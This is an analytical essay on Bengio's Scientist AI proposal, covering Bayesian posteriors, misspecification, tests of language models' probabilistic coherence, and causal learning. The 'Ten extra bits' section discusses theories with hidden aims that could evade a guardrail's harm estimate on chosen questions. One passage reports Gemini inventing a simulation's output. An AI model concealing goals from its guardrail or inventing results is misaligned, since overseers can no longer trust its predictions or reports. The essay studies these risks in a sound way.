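Machine learning researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports examples in image recognition, language processing and several areas of medicine.

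In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate. The researchers then tested whether the models recognized that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

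Both sides can use this result. It confirms that ordinary training picks one of several solutions that the test data does not distinguish. It also shows that different random starts can lead to different ones, so an ensemble would have shown some disagreement. But a model that understood the role of word order would have been right nearly every time. None of the hundred models came close, and an ensemble can only average over the solutions its training runs find.

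Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared ensembles with a much closer approximation to the exact posterior in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They used hundreds of specialized processors to run a slow but accurate form of Markov chain Monte Carlo on medium-sized networks. On test data similar to the training data, averaging over the posterior did better than ordinary training or an ensemble. The ensemble's predictions differed from the posterior's, but were closer to them than those of a standard fast approximation. When they changed the test images, for example by adding noise, averaging over the posterior did surprisingly badly.

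*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, explains why. Suppose a pixel in the corner is black in every training image. The parameters attached to that pixel never affect the loss, so the posterior leaves them as random as they were under the prior. If noise brightens the pixel in a new image, these random parameters disturb the prediction. Ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters shrinks them towards zero, where they do no harm. In this case, one regularized network predicts better than a faithful average over all the alternatives, because the prior fills that average with networks that respond randomly to the pixel.

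That is strong evidence for the sceptics' claim that a Bayesian method depends on its prior in new situations, but it concerns a posterior over a network's parameters. Bengio and colleagues point out that most earlier work combining deep learning with Bayesian methods dealt with such posteriors, whereas they propose a single network that generates a distribution over causal models.

A posterior over a network's parameters can behave very differently from a posterior over theories. Reordering the 100 units in one layer, together with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged, and there are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. A posterior over parameters treats these as separate possibilities, although they all amount to one theory. A bell-curve prior over each parameter also doesn't favour short explanations. A written theory in which the corner pixel matters would need extra bits to specify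 how, so a prior that favours short theories would give it a lower probability.

The experiments on parameters therefore don't refute Scientist AI, but its supporters can't cite the successful ones as evidence for it either. A more direct test would compare two methods that use the same language for short causal models. One would run many separate searches for a good model and average the resulting models as an ensemble. The other would be a GFlowNet that samples from the language, with the same prior and the same amount of computation. If the two did equally well in new situations, the benefit would come from having explicit theories, as the sceptic claimed.

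### Theories that nobody has proposed

A deeper objection applies even to a perfect method for weighing theories. *Against strong bayesianism* accepts Bayesian statistics but denies that Bayesian reasoning is a useful ideal for thinking about human-level AI. Unlike the ideal, any real system has to come up with a theory before it can weigh it. The prior in Scientist AI gives some weight to every possible program, but the network will examine only a tiny fraction of them.

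Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a search for mountains. Each point on a map is a theory, and its altitude is the theory's probability. The learner is like a visually impaired person with an altimeter, who can measure the altitude where they stand but cannot see into the distance. The shape of known mountains may suggest where to look for others, but the searcher cannot be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot.

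In the earlier example, theories A and B together gave a future event a probability of 0.5. Suppose the missing third theory, which would have four times B's weight, gives the event a probability of 0.05. Including it would lower the average to 0.17. Nothing in the disagreement between A and B suggests that the probability should be so low.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of good alternatives to their theories. Much of science works by elimination, in which researchers compare the explanations they can think of and accept the one that fits best. This is reliable only if the true explanation is among them. Stanford's examples come mainly from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that all parts of the body release particles that collect in the reproductive organs and carry traits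 to the next generation. He did not seriously consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. The evidence of the time supported that idea too, and later biologists accepted it. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Because it happened so often in the past, he concludes that some of today's theories probably have good rivals that nobody has thought of.

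As a partial answer, Bengio and colleagues would give the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses, so that it could evaluate each one by its prior and likelihood. This would ensure that the system doesn't miss a theory that a human scientist has already proposed, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the discovery of better theories.

Weighing published theories can help when scientists have overlooked a good one. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, two years before Darwin published his particle theory of inheritance, but most biologists overlooked them until 1900. A system with access to everything in print could have weighed Mendel's theory straight away. But access to the literature would not have explained the orbit of Mercury, which turns slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain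 Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet was responsible. A system that weighed every theory available then might have given most of its confidence to this planet, which does not exist. The correct explanation, general relativity, did not exist until 1915.

An AI could also invent theories and test far more of them than people can, so Stanford's argument from human history may apply to it less strongly. But a generator that learns from human theories is most likely to propose similar ones. One could reserve some prior weight for "none of the above", but Bayes' rule also needs a likelihood, and nobody can calculate how probable the data are under an unstated theory.

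### When every theory on the list is false

If the true theory is missing, it might seem that the weights would stay spread out and signal the problem. Often they do the opposite. Suppose a machine has a fault on 30% of days. The list contains only theory A, which puts the rate at 20%, and theory B, which puts it at 50%, and the two start with equal weights. After 100 days with 30 faults, the odds of A to B are

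$$\left(\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right)^{30}\left(\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)^{70} \approx 224$$

After 1,000 days with 300 faults, the odds in favor of theory A are more than 10²³ to 1. Theory A has practically all the weight, although it is false, and the system predicts a fault rate of 20% with no apparent uncertainty. If the operator requires a rate below 25%, the machine will pass the check when it should fail. More data will strengthen the mistake, because A remains closer to the truth than B. Statisticians call this misspecification. No theory on the list matches the process that produced the data, so the weight moves to whichever theory is least wrong.

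The outcome can even depend on luck. Suppose the true rate is 50% and the two theories put it at 40% and 60%. They are equally wrong, but each day with a fault multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each day without one divides them by 1.5. Over 10,000 days, the numbers of days with and without a fault will typically differ by about 100. This gives odds of around 10¹⁷ to 1 for one theory, and a second run could give similar odds for the other.

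This is a serious problem for Scientist AI because Bengio says a superintelligent AI must not make confidently wrong predictions about harm. Neither averaging over the theories nor longer training would correct this error, or any other that all the theories share.

The 2026 paper excludes this possibility by assumption. Its formal argument requires a realizable model class, meaning that at least one of the causal models is correct. A model is correct if conditioning the prior on it gives exactly the true probabilities of everything in the system's world, including those that govern which observations enter the dataset. In the machine example, adding a theory C with a fault rate of 30% would be enough. Even if C began with a thousandth of A's weight, it would be ahead by more than a billion to 1 after 1,000 days.

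Bengio and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that their language can express every known scientific model. The language includes computer code of any length, and they rely on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a program can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can.

This makes the assumption much more plausible than it would be for two fixed fault rates. But the thesis is about calculation, and it does not imply that some program gives the exact probabilities of everything the system might observe. The requirement also concerns the ideal posterior, whereas a real network would often have to rely on approximations such as chemistry, so the theories it uses may all be slightly false even if a correct program exists. Slight errors may be harmless for most questions, but a guardrail will also face questions far from the data on which those approximations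 worked.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their 2026 paper. They write that the posterior itself can be mistaken because of misspecification, and they compare the remaining overconfident answers to well-established theories that fail when new experiments reach untested conditions. Their safety theorem measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, not the true ones, and leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. The theorem therefore gives no protection against a disaster that every theory with significant weight rules out.

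### Ten extra bits

Another worry is that a theory could fit the data well and still contain a hidden aim. Bengio and colleagues, who cite the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for this worry, think this is unlikely. Adding a goal-directed agent to a causal model takes extra instructions, and 10 extra bits divide the prior weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Elaborate plans would need many more bits. The theory would also lose accuracy by using computation for planning. They add that the threat needs more research.

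The design averages over theories, which strengthens this reply. A theory with a thousandth of the total weight can change an averaged answer by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it could not lower an estimated risk of 40% to a safe-looking 1%. A system that relied on one randomly chosen theory would lack this protection.

The penalty may not be enough, because it applies to each theory separately and many theories could have hidden aims. If 50 10-bit additions to the honest theory each produced such a theory, together they would have almost 5% of the honest theory's weight. The evidence may not reduce this share, because a theory with a hidden aim can match the honest one on all past data and differ only on a future question that matters to the hidden agent.

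Unusual questions can also magnify a small weight. Suppose a question's premise has a probability of one in a million under the honest theory and one half under a theory with a hidden aim. The second theory starts with 1/1,024 of the honest theory's weight but has 99.8% of the combined weight once the system conditions on the premise. The proposed filter for improbable premises might not catch this question, because the second theory raises the premise's overall probability to about one in 2,000.

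Critics also question whether a hidden aim has to add bits to a program. A program with simple laws can produce complicated results, which might include goal-directed beings that are not written into the program. Christiano worries that such beings could deliberately influence the predictions someone draws from it. This is speculative, and simulating a whole world would take far more computation than a practical network has. But it shows that a program's length is a poor measure of how much agency it can produce.

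In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue instead that a posterior can include models of malicious agents without itself being malicious. If such an agent were a leading explanation of the data, users could discover it by asking for explanations. The system would also assign a high probability to the harm the agent might do, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This works well for a theory that accurately describes a dangerous agent, but less well for one whose own predictions serve a hidden aim, because that theory would predict "no harm" exactly where the prediction was false.

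*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as an agentic AI. A sceptic in a forum discussion argued more narrowly that Bayes' rule alone does not exclude a theory with hidden aims, so any guarantee against such theories has to come from some additional property. Readability could be that property, because people could then inspect the theories for hidden aims.

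## Do language models already reason as Bayesians?

If a language model already updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever it read new evidence, an explicit posterior over theories would add little. The theory that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference gives some reason to expect such updating, but it assumes a perfectly trained network. Results from real models are mixed, and they depend heavily on whether the model can write out its reasoning before it answers and whether all the questions come up in one conversation.

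*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports the broadest set of tests. It checks whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with each other, compares them with a computed Bayesian answer, and measures how much the errors hurt performance when the probabilities were used to choose experiments.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and, in a separate conversation, an 88% chance that it would not. Someone betting at these prices would pay $0.35 for a ticket worth $1 if China did either, and $0.88 for a ticket worth $1 if it did neither. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor spends $1.23 to get $1 back. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch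 book exactly when no probability distribution could produce those probabilities.

Filbry and colleagues looked for three kinds of contradiction in questions about future events. The first is the one above, where the probabilities of an event and its opposite don't add up to one. Second, a model can give a narrow event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. For example, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. Third, a model can give different answers to two wordings of the same question.

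The researchers tried ten scenarios of each kind on three models. When they asked each question in a new conversation, most scenarios produced a contradiction for almost every combination of model and scenario kind. When they asked related questions in a single conversation, the share of scenarios with a contradiction fell to 10% for Gemini and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model.

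This test counts any contradiction, however small, and the models answered with some randomness, so part of the high rate may be noise. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of the contradictions instead. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, in separate queries, for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as the next return falling within a certain range. A program then found the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167. Buying a third of a ticket on each smaller range and selling a third of a ticket on the combined range earns about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

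The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. Much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, fell in between, so newer models are not always more coherent. Noise explains little of the result for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95% of the time. Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect and increased its incoherence by up to ten times. Even a note that the user's phone battery was at 70% made a significant difference. Asking about all 14 events in one query removed almost all the incoherence.

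Incoherence always adds some error. If we lower both of Gemini's Taiwan forecasts by 0.115, to 0.235 and 0.765, so that they add up to one, the sum of their squared errors falls by about 0.026 whether or not the blockade happens. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. The more coherent of the 15 models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), although accuracy varied much less than coherence. Differences in general ability could explain why the same models did well on both measures.

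Separate conversations are the relevant case for Scientist AI because the Predictor would also answer each query without seeing its earlier answers. Its designers rely on training to reduce contradictions, and language models can be trained for this too. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews proposes using the size of the best Dutch book as a training penalty, which requires no knowledge of how events turned out. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, had already made small language models more coherent by training them further on text they had generated themselves.

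### Distance from the Bayesian answer

Probabilities can be coherent and still be far from what the evidence supports. Filbry and colleagues measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{h} p(h)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h)}{q(h)}$$

where $p(h)$ is the correct posterior probability of hypothesis $h$ and $q(h)$ is the model's. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. Otherwise, it is the average number of extra bits of log loss that a forecaster suffers by using $q$ when $p$ is correct.

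To know the correct posterior, the researchers built ProteinWorld, a game about invented proteins. The prompt lists the proteins, their prior probabilities and the formulas that connect them to experimental results. In a small example with four equally probable proteins, a measurement was −1.47. The formulas give this value a probability density of 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and nearly zero for the other two proteins. The correct posterior is therefore 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase.

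Gemma 4 31B, answering without reasoning, gave 0.643 and 0.357. The divergence is

$$0.967 \log_2 \frac{0.967}{0.643} + 0.033 \log_2 \frac{0.033}{0.357} \approx 0.57 - 0.11 = 0.46 \text{ bits}$$

The model correctly identified the more probable candidate but gave the alternative about ten times too much weight. When it could reason before answering, it calculated the density for each protein, divided each by the total and returned the correct posterior.

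The full test had five invented worlds, each with eight proteins and six experiments. A second game, Twenty Questions, used 40 animals. This game doesn't specify probabilities, so the researchers computed the Bayesian answer from the model's own judgments. If a model gives a penguin a 0.95 chance of a "yes" to "Does it swim?" and a sparrow a 0.05 chance, a "yes" should multiply the odds of penguin to sparrow by 19. The game therefore tests whether a model's updates are consistent with its own judgments, even if those judgments are wrong.

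When they answered without reasoning, all five models in these games were far from the Bayesian answer after only a few pieces of evidence. Three of them could also reason before answering. Reasoning brought the divergence close to zero in the simple version of ProteinWorld. It also helped all three models in Twenty Questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, each experiment depends on several hidden attributes, and the posterior has no exact formula. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on this version. The table shows one example with two experimental results.

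| Protein | Bayesian answer | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, so it made up the output. Its answer diverged from the Bayesian posterior by about 1.5 bits. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough averages and assigned zero probability to two proteins whose combined posterior was 0.42. The divergence rose to about 7 bits, even after the researchers replaced each zero with one in a million. Once Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and came very close to the Bayesian answer.

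These results show that current models can apply Bayes' rule when given the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihoods. ProteinWorld leaves out the problem of theories that nobody has proposed, because the right protein is always on the list. In its successful solutions, the model also computes an explicit posterior, one hypothesis at a time. That supports the view that developers can get such a posterior from a language model by asking for it, but it doesn't show that a posterior is unnecessary.

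### What poor updating costs

For the third test, a program used the model's current probabilities to choose the experiment that should reduce uncertainty the most. The researchers compared the model with an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments, and scored both by the probability they gave to the right answer. Without reasoning, every model finished at least 30 percentage points behind the ideal agent in both games. With reasoning, the gap narrowed. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent in the simple ProteinWorld, and Gemini with Python matched it in the hard one.

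Poor updating therefore hurt performance a lot, but the final scores in ProteinWorld are weak evidence of how well an agent chooses experiments. There were six experiments and six turns, so any agent that never repeated an experiment had run all six by the end. The remaining gap mainly reflects how well the model used the evidence. Twenty Questions is a better test of how well an agent chooses because the number of possible questions is unlimited. Neither game measures the harm done by contradictions between conversations.

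Filbry and colleagues also tested whether a model still benefits from a program that tracks its hypotheses. BED-LLM, a system for Twenty Questions, uses the language model only for small judgments, such as how a given animal would answer a given question, and calculates the rest itself. The researchers compared it with a single prompt that told the model to list up to ten possible animals and work out the most informative question. With three recent reasoning models, the prompt did as well as BED-LLM and sometimes better.

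The prompt still asked for a list of hypotheses, so the model now kept track of them in its reasoning. Filbry and colleagues conclude that such programs could impose fewer restrictions, but they favor keeping an explicit record of the probabilities. The record would keep answers coherent across conversations and let people inspect the probabilities. Supporters of Scientist AI want explicit theories partly for the same reasons.

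### Predictions that drift

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes an older test of what happens when a model continues its own data. In its hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial have finished, and a company asks a language model to fill in the results for the other 50.

Suppose that 30 of the 50 patients recovered. A Bayesian who started with all recovery rates equally probable gives the next patient a 31/52 chance of recovery, or about 0.596. If the model invents a recovery for that patient, the chance for the following one rises to 32/53, and if it invents a failure, the chance falls to 31/53. Averaged over the two cases, it is

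$$\frac{31}{52}\cdot\frac{32}{53} + \frac{21}{52}\cdot\frac{31}{53} = \frac{31}{52}$$

which is the same as before. Invented patients are not evidence, so on average they should not change the prediction. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A Bayesian must satisfy it if the order of the patients carries no information.

Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 on strings of zeros and ones, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short text records of symptoms and diseases. Most models passed on short continuations of the zeros and ones, but GPT-4 often failed, and failures became more common in longer continuations. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test on the bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both clearly failed it on the text records. The largest GPT-3 model did better than its two successors on the zeros and ones. The researchers suggest that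 instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may have made the later models worse.

They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but the test shows only that the models did not treat the patients as interchangeable, which the company needs them to do. It doesn't rule out a posterior over kinds of text. Order often matters in ordinary documents, and a list of results may follow a trend or come from someone who chose what to report, so a perfect Bayesian predictor of documents could expect the 100th entry to differ from the 51st. A later paper, *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), reads the model's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples, which helps separate real drift from sampling noise. The review *Everything Is Prediction* concludes that real models only partly pass tests of this kind.

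Larger models may come closer to Bayesian reasoning, but the earlier evidence is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites work in which larger models broke several rules of logic and probability less often, but also a study that found no improvement in Bayesian consistency. The paper introduces a score for how closely a model's changes in probability follow Bayes' rule.

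### Learning from an ideal updater

If a model doesn't update well, developers can train it to. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated flight-booking service. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer prefers. It has to infer from these choices how much the customer cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. There are only 624 possible customers, so a program can compute the posterior over them exactly.

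This ideal program was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely better than chance. The best untrained model, Llama 3 70B, reached 58% after five rounds, and human participants reached 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much, but these models were older than the reasoning models in ProteinWorld. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everybody wants the cheapest flight.

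Qiu and colleagues then trained two copies of Gemma. One learned to imitate an assistant that always knew the customer's true choice, and its final accuracy rose to 61%. The other learned to imitate the ideal program, including its wrong guesses, and reached 76%. Two other models showed the same pattern. The improvement also carried over to hotel recommendations and to online shopping with real products, where the exact posterior is hard to compute.

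Training on the ideal program's guesses works better than training on the correct answers, probably because the model learns faster from limited data. In the first round, the customer's true choice depends on preferences that the assistant cannot yet infer, which makes it a very noisy training example. The ideal program's guess depends only on the available evidence. With unlimited examples, log loss on the true choices should also lead to the right probabilities. This is some support for the 2025 plan to train an inference machine on cases weighted by a posterior.

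*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines what the two kinds of training change inside Gemma. The model that imitated the ideal program agreed with its recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. When it disagreed, it was also more likely to favour the program's second choice over its last. The researchers could read estimates of the customer's preferences from the middle layers of both models, but the imitating model's estimates were closer to the exact posterior. Copying its estimates into the other model improved that model's recommendations, though not to the level of the imitating model.

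This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test of the training signal, because the two models had the same starting point, task and training procedure. But both began as next-token predictors, and the extra training also used next-token prediction, this time on the ideal program's recommendations. Supporters of Scientist AI can point out that the model performed near chance after ordinary pretraining. Defenders of language models can reply that pretraining had produced a network that could learn the skill from a modest number of examples and use it in other tasks. The results from reasoning models in ProteinWorld are just as ambiguous, since developers usually add reinforcement learning to pretraining to make models reason well.

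### Stated probabilities and actions

Most of these experiments take a model's stated probability as its belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, instead test whether models' stated probabilities account for their actions. They point out that this is separate from coherence, since a decision maker can sincerely act on probabilities that break the rules of probability theory. A model could also state coherent probabilities and then act on something else. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a related gap in the model trained on true choices, whose network contained more information about the customer than its recommendations used.

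The gap matters most for an agent that makes its own decisions. In Scientist AI, the scaffold acts on the stated probability, so the probability itself has to be accurate.

The flight, protein and animal tasks also leave out most of what makes science difficult. A researcher studying a new disease has no list of 624 possible causes and no formula for the results that each would produce. Twenty Questions comes somewhat closer, because the model has to generate the animals itself, but most of them already appear in its training text. No exact posterior exists for an open scientific question, so researchers cannot use the divergence test there. They can still use coherence tests and check forecasts against later events.

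### The same data and the same computation

The experiment proposed earlier, in which a Predictor and language models learn from the same artificial documents with the same amount of computation, could settle whether training for an explicit posterior adds anything. The Bayesian teacher in the flight experiments needed an exact posterior, which is easy to compute for 624 customers but impossible for the whole of medicine. The computation used to approximate the posterior should therefore count toward the Predictor's total.

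For a fair comparison, both systems also need the same amount of computation when answering and the same access to code. In ProteinWorld, reasoning and Python closed most of the gap without any new training. A Predictor that averaged over a thousand sets of statements might beat a language model that answered in a single pass only because it used more computation.

The questions should come in separate conversations, where language models contradict themselves most, and the prompts should not list the possible explanations. Some of the true explanations should be missing from the training text, to test whether either system can find them. Under these conditions, longer reasoning or better tools could not explain an advantage for the Predictor.

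## Can causal theories be learned from recorded data?

In ProteinWorld, the prompt gave the model the formulas that connect each protein to the results of each experiment. A Scientist AI would have to learn such connections from recorded data, and most of its uses require them to be causal. For example, a guardrail must estimate the probability of harm if an agent takes a certain action. Correlations in past data show only how often harm followed when somebody took that action, and the two numbers can differ greatly.

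### Observing a treatment and giving it

In a causal model, the direct causes of a variable are its parents, and the rule that computes it from them and from noise is its mechanism. *DAG-FM* (2026), which presents a method for learning such models, writes this as

$$X_i = f_i(X_{\text{pa}(i)}, U_i)$$

where $X_{\text{pa}(i)}$ stands for the parents of the variable $X_i$ and $U_i$ for its noise. An arrow from each parent to its child gives a causal graph, in which no variable can be its own ancestor.

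Consider 1,000 patients and three variables: whether the illness is severe, whether the patient takes a drug, and whether the patient recovers. Half the cases are severe. Doctors give the drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, so severity is a parent of treatment. Severity and treatment are both parents of recovery.

| | With the drug | Recovered | Without the drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
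| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in both groups. Yet patients who took it recovered less often overall, because most of them were severely ill to begin with.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves every other mechanism alone. The do operator expresses this, so $do(T=1)$ means that everybody gets the drug, whatever the doctors would have decided. In the graph, it removes the arrow from severity to treatment. If $R$ is recovery, $T$ is treatment and $s$ is the severity, the probability of recovery for a patient whom we observe taking the drug is

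$$P(R \mid T=1) = \sum_s P(s \mid T=1)\,P(R \mid T=1, s) = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$$

and the probability if we give everyone the drug is

$$P(R \mid do(T=1)) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(R \mid T=1, s) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70$$

The only difference is the weight on severe cases, which is 0.8 among patients who took the drug and 0.5 among all patients. If nobody gets the drug, the same calculation gives 0.50, compared with 0.62 in the records. A system that confused observing with intervening would therefore advise against a drug that helps.

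Counterfactual questions go further and concern what would have happened to a particular patient. Suppose a severely ill patient did not take the drug and did not recover. To work out whether the drug would have saved this patient, we use the outcome to narrow down the noise, change the treatment, and recompute the outcome with the same noise. Let the noise be a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and let severely ill patients recover if it is below 0.3 without the drug or below 0.5 with it. This patient did not recover, so the number was at least 0.3. The drug would have saved the patient if the number was between 0.3 and 0.5, which has a probability of 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

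That answer depends on an assumption about the mechanism that no trial can check. Another model could draw two independent numbers, one for the outcome with the drug and one for the outcome without it. The patient's failure to recover would then give no information about the other number, and the answer would be 50%. Both models give the same probabilities for every record and every trial of the drug, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without it, so any preference between them must come from the prior.

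### When nobody records the severity

Severity is a common cause of treatment and recovery. If the records include severity, we can correct for it, as the formula for the intervention does. If they don't, we have only the bottom row of the table, and many causal models fit that row perfectly. In one, the drug slightly reduces the chance of recovery and there is no hidden cause, while in another the drug helps but a hidden cause makes it look harmful.

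We can calculate the range of recovery rates that the records allow if everybody took the drug. Of the 1,000 patients, 290 took it and recovered, and 210 took it and did not. The other 500 never took it, so the records don't show how they would have responded. If none of them would have recovered with the drug, the rate would be 29%. If all of them would have, it would be 79%. Records from a million more patients at the same hospitals would not narrow this range.

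*FoundCause* (2026), which presents a neural network for finding causal graphs, notes that observations identify the graph only under additional assumptions, which real data may violate. One of the most common assumptions is that there are no hidden common causes. This is hard to defend for medical or social records, where people usually choose treatments and policies for reasons that also affect the outcome.

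### Two graphs for one table

Even without hidden causes, several graphs can fit the same data. In the earlier simulation of mornings, rain causes wet grass, but we can reverse the arrow and choose new probabilities that reproduce every frequency.

| | Rain causes wet grass | Wet grass causes rain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the cause | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Probability of the effect, given the cause | 0.90 | 0.69 |
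| Probability of the effect, without the cause | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Mornings with both | 18% | 18% |
| Probability of rain if someone hoses the lawn | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The two models differ only in what they predict will happen when someone acts, such as by turning on a garden hose. The table records no actions, so our knowledge that a hose does not bring rain must come from something other than counting the mornings in the table.

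With three or more variables, observations can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, and that the sprinkler runs on a timer. Rain and the sprinkler are then unrelated in general, but related on mornings when the grass is wet, because if the sprinkler was off, it probably rained. A graph with both arrows pointing at the grass predicts this pattern. The chain from rain to grass to sprinkler, the reversed chain, and a graph in which the grass causes both all predict the opposite, that rain and the sprinkler are related in general but unrelated once we know whether the grass is wet. The data can therefore rule out these three graphs in favour of the first, but if the data showed the opposite pattern, we could not tell which of the three was correct.

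Graphs that predict the same pattern of dependence and independence form a Markov equivalence class. According to the survey *Causal Foundation Models* (2026), observational data can in general identify only this class, not a single graph. Further assumptions about the form of the mechanisms can narrow the class. *FoundCause*, for example, supplies its network with statistics that often differ between a cause and its effect.

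The pair of theories in Bengio and colleagues' paper is stranger. In one, mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds, and in the other, pounds determine kilograms. Someone could settle the question about rain by hosing the lawn, but nobody can change an object's mass in pounds without changing its mass in kilograms. The formalism still gives a result for such a change. Suppose we set the mass of a 1-kilogram object to 10 pounds. If kilograms determine pounds, the model predicts that the object's mass is still 1 kilogram, whereas if pounds determine kilograms, it predicts about 4.5 kilograms. The first prediction is absurd, and so is the other model's prediction if we set the kilograms instead.

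This pair is harmless for anyone who asks only about interventions that people can carry out. But it shows that a variable expressed in language is not always a separate part of the world that someone could adjust. A design with a variable for every meaningful sentence will contain a huge number of such pairs, such as "the shop is open" and "the shop is not closed". Bengio and colleagues write that they do not handle logical constraints natively and expect to need a formalism that handles them better.

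### The objection that learning causes requires action

A critic of Scientist AI argued in a forum post that there are strong theoretical reasons to think nobody can understand the world without acting in it. A correlation may come from a cause, a reversed cause, a common cause or a biased selection of cases, and telling these apart requires causal assumptions or actions. The critic saw a central contradiction in the plan, which aims for causal models but relies on conditional probabilities. These express only associations, however much data the system has. Reinforcement learning, which Scientist AI is meant to avoid, lets a system learn new causal models by acting.

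The system weighs theories by conditioning on data, but the theories themselves can be causal, and each causal theory implies what an intervention would do. A posterior over causal models therefore gives coherent causal predictions. The critic's point about conditional probabilities confuses how the system weighs theories with the content of those theories. The critic is right, however, that data without interventions cannot shift weight between theories that differ only about interventions.

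A commenter on the post replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, because causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they describe causes in ordinary language. The critic answered that time order doesn't solve much, and that a system relying on what people have written about causes would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

Bengio and colleagues use time order by allowing only causal models in which no parent has a later date than its child. If rain fell at night and the grass was wet in the morning, this rule excludes the model in which wet grass causes rain. But it doesn't help with the hidden severity of an illness, because severity comes before both the treatment and the recovery. It also can't determine the direction of causation when all the variables are measured at the same time, as in the protein data discussed below.

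### Keeping both theories

A Bayesian can reply that a system does not have to choose between equivalent graphs. If it gives the two models of rain equal weight, it will report a probability of about 0.45 for rain after someone hoses the lawn. This is a poor forecast, but it accurately summarizes the evidence in the table, and a user who asks for the prediction under each theory will see that one gives 0.20 and the other 0.69.

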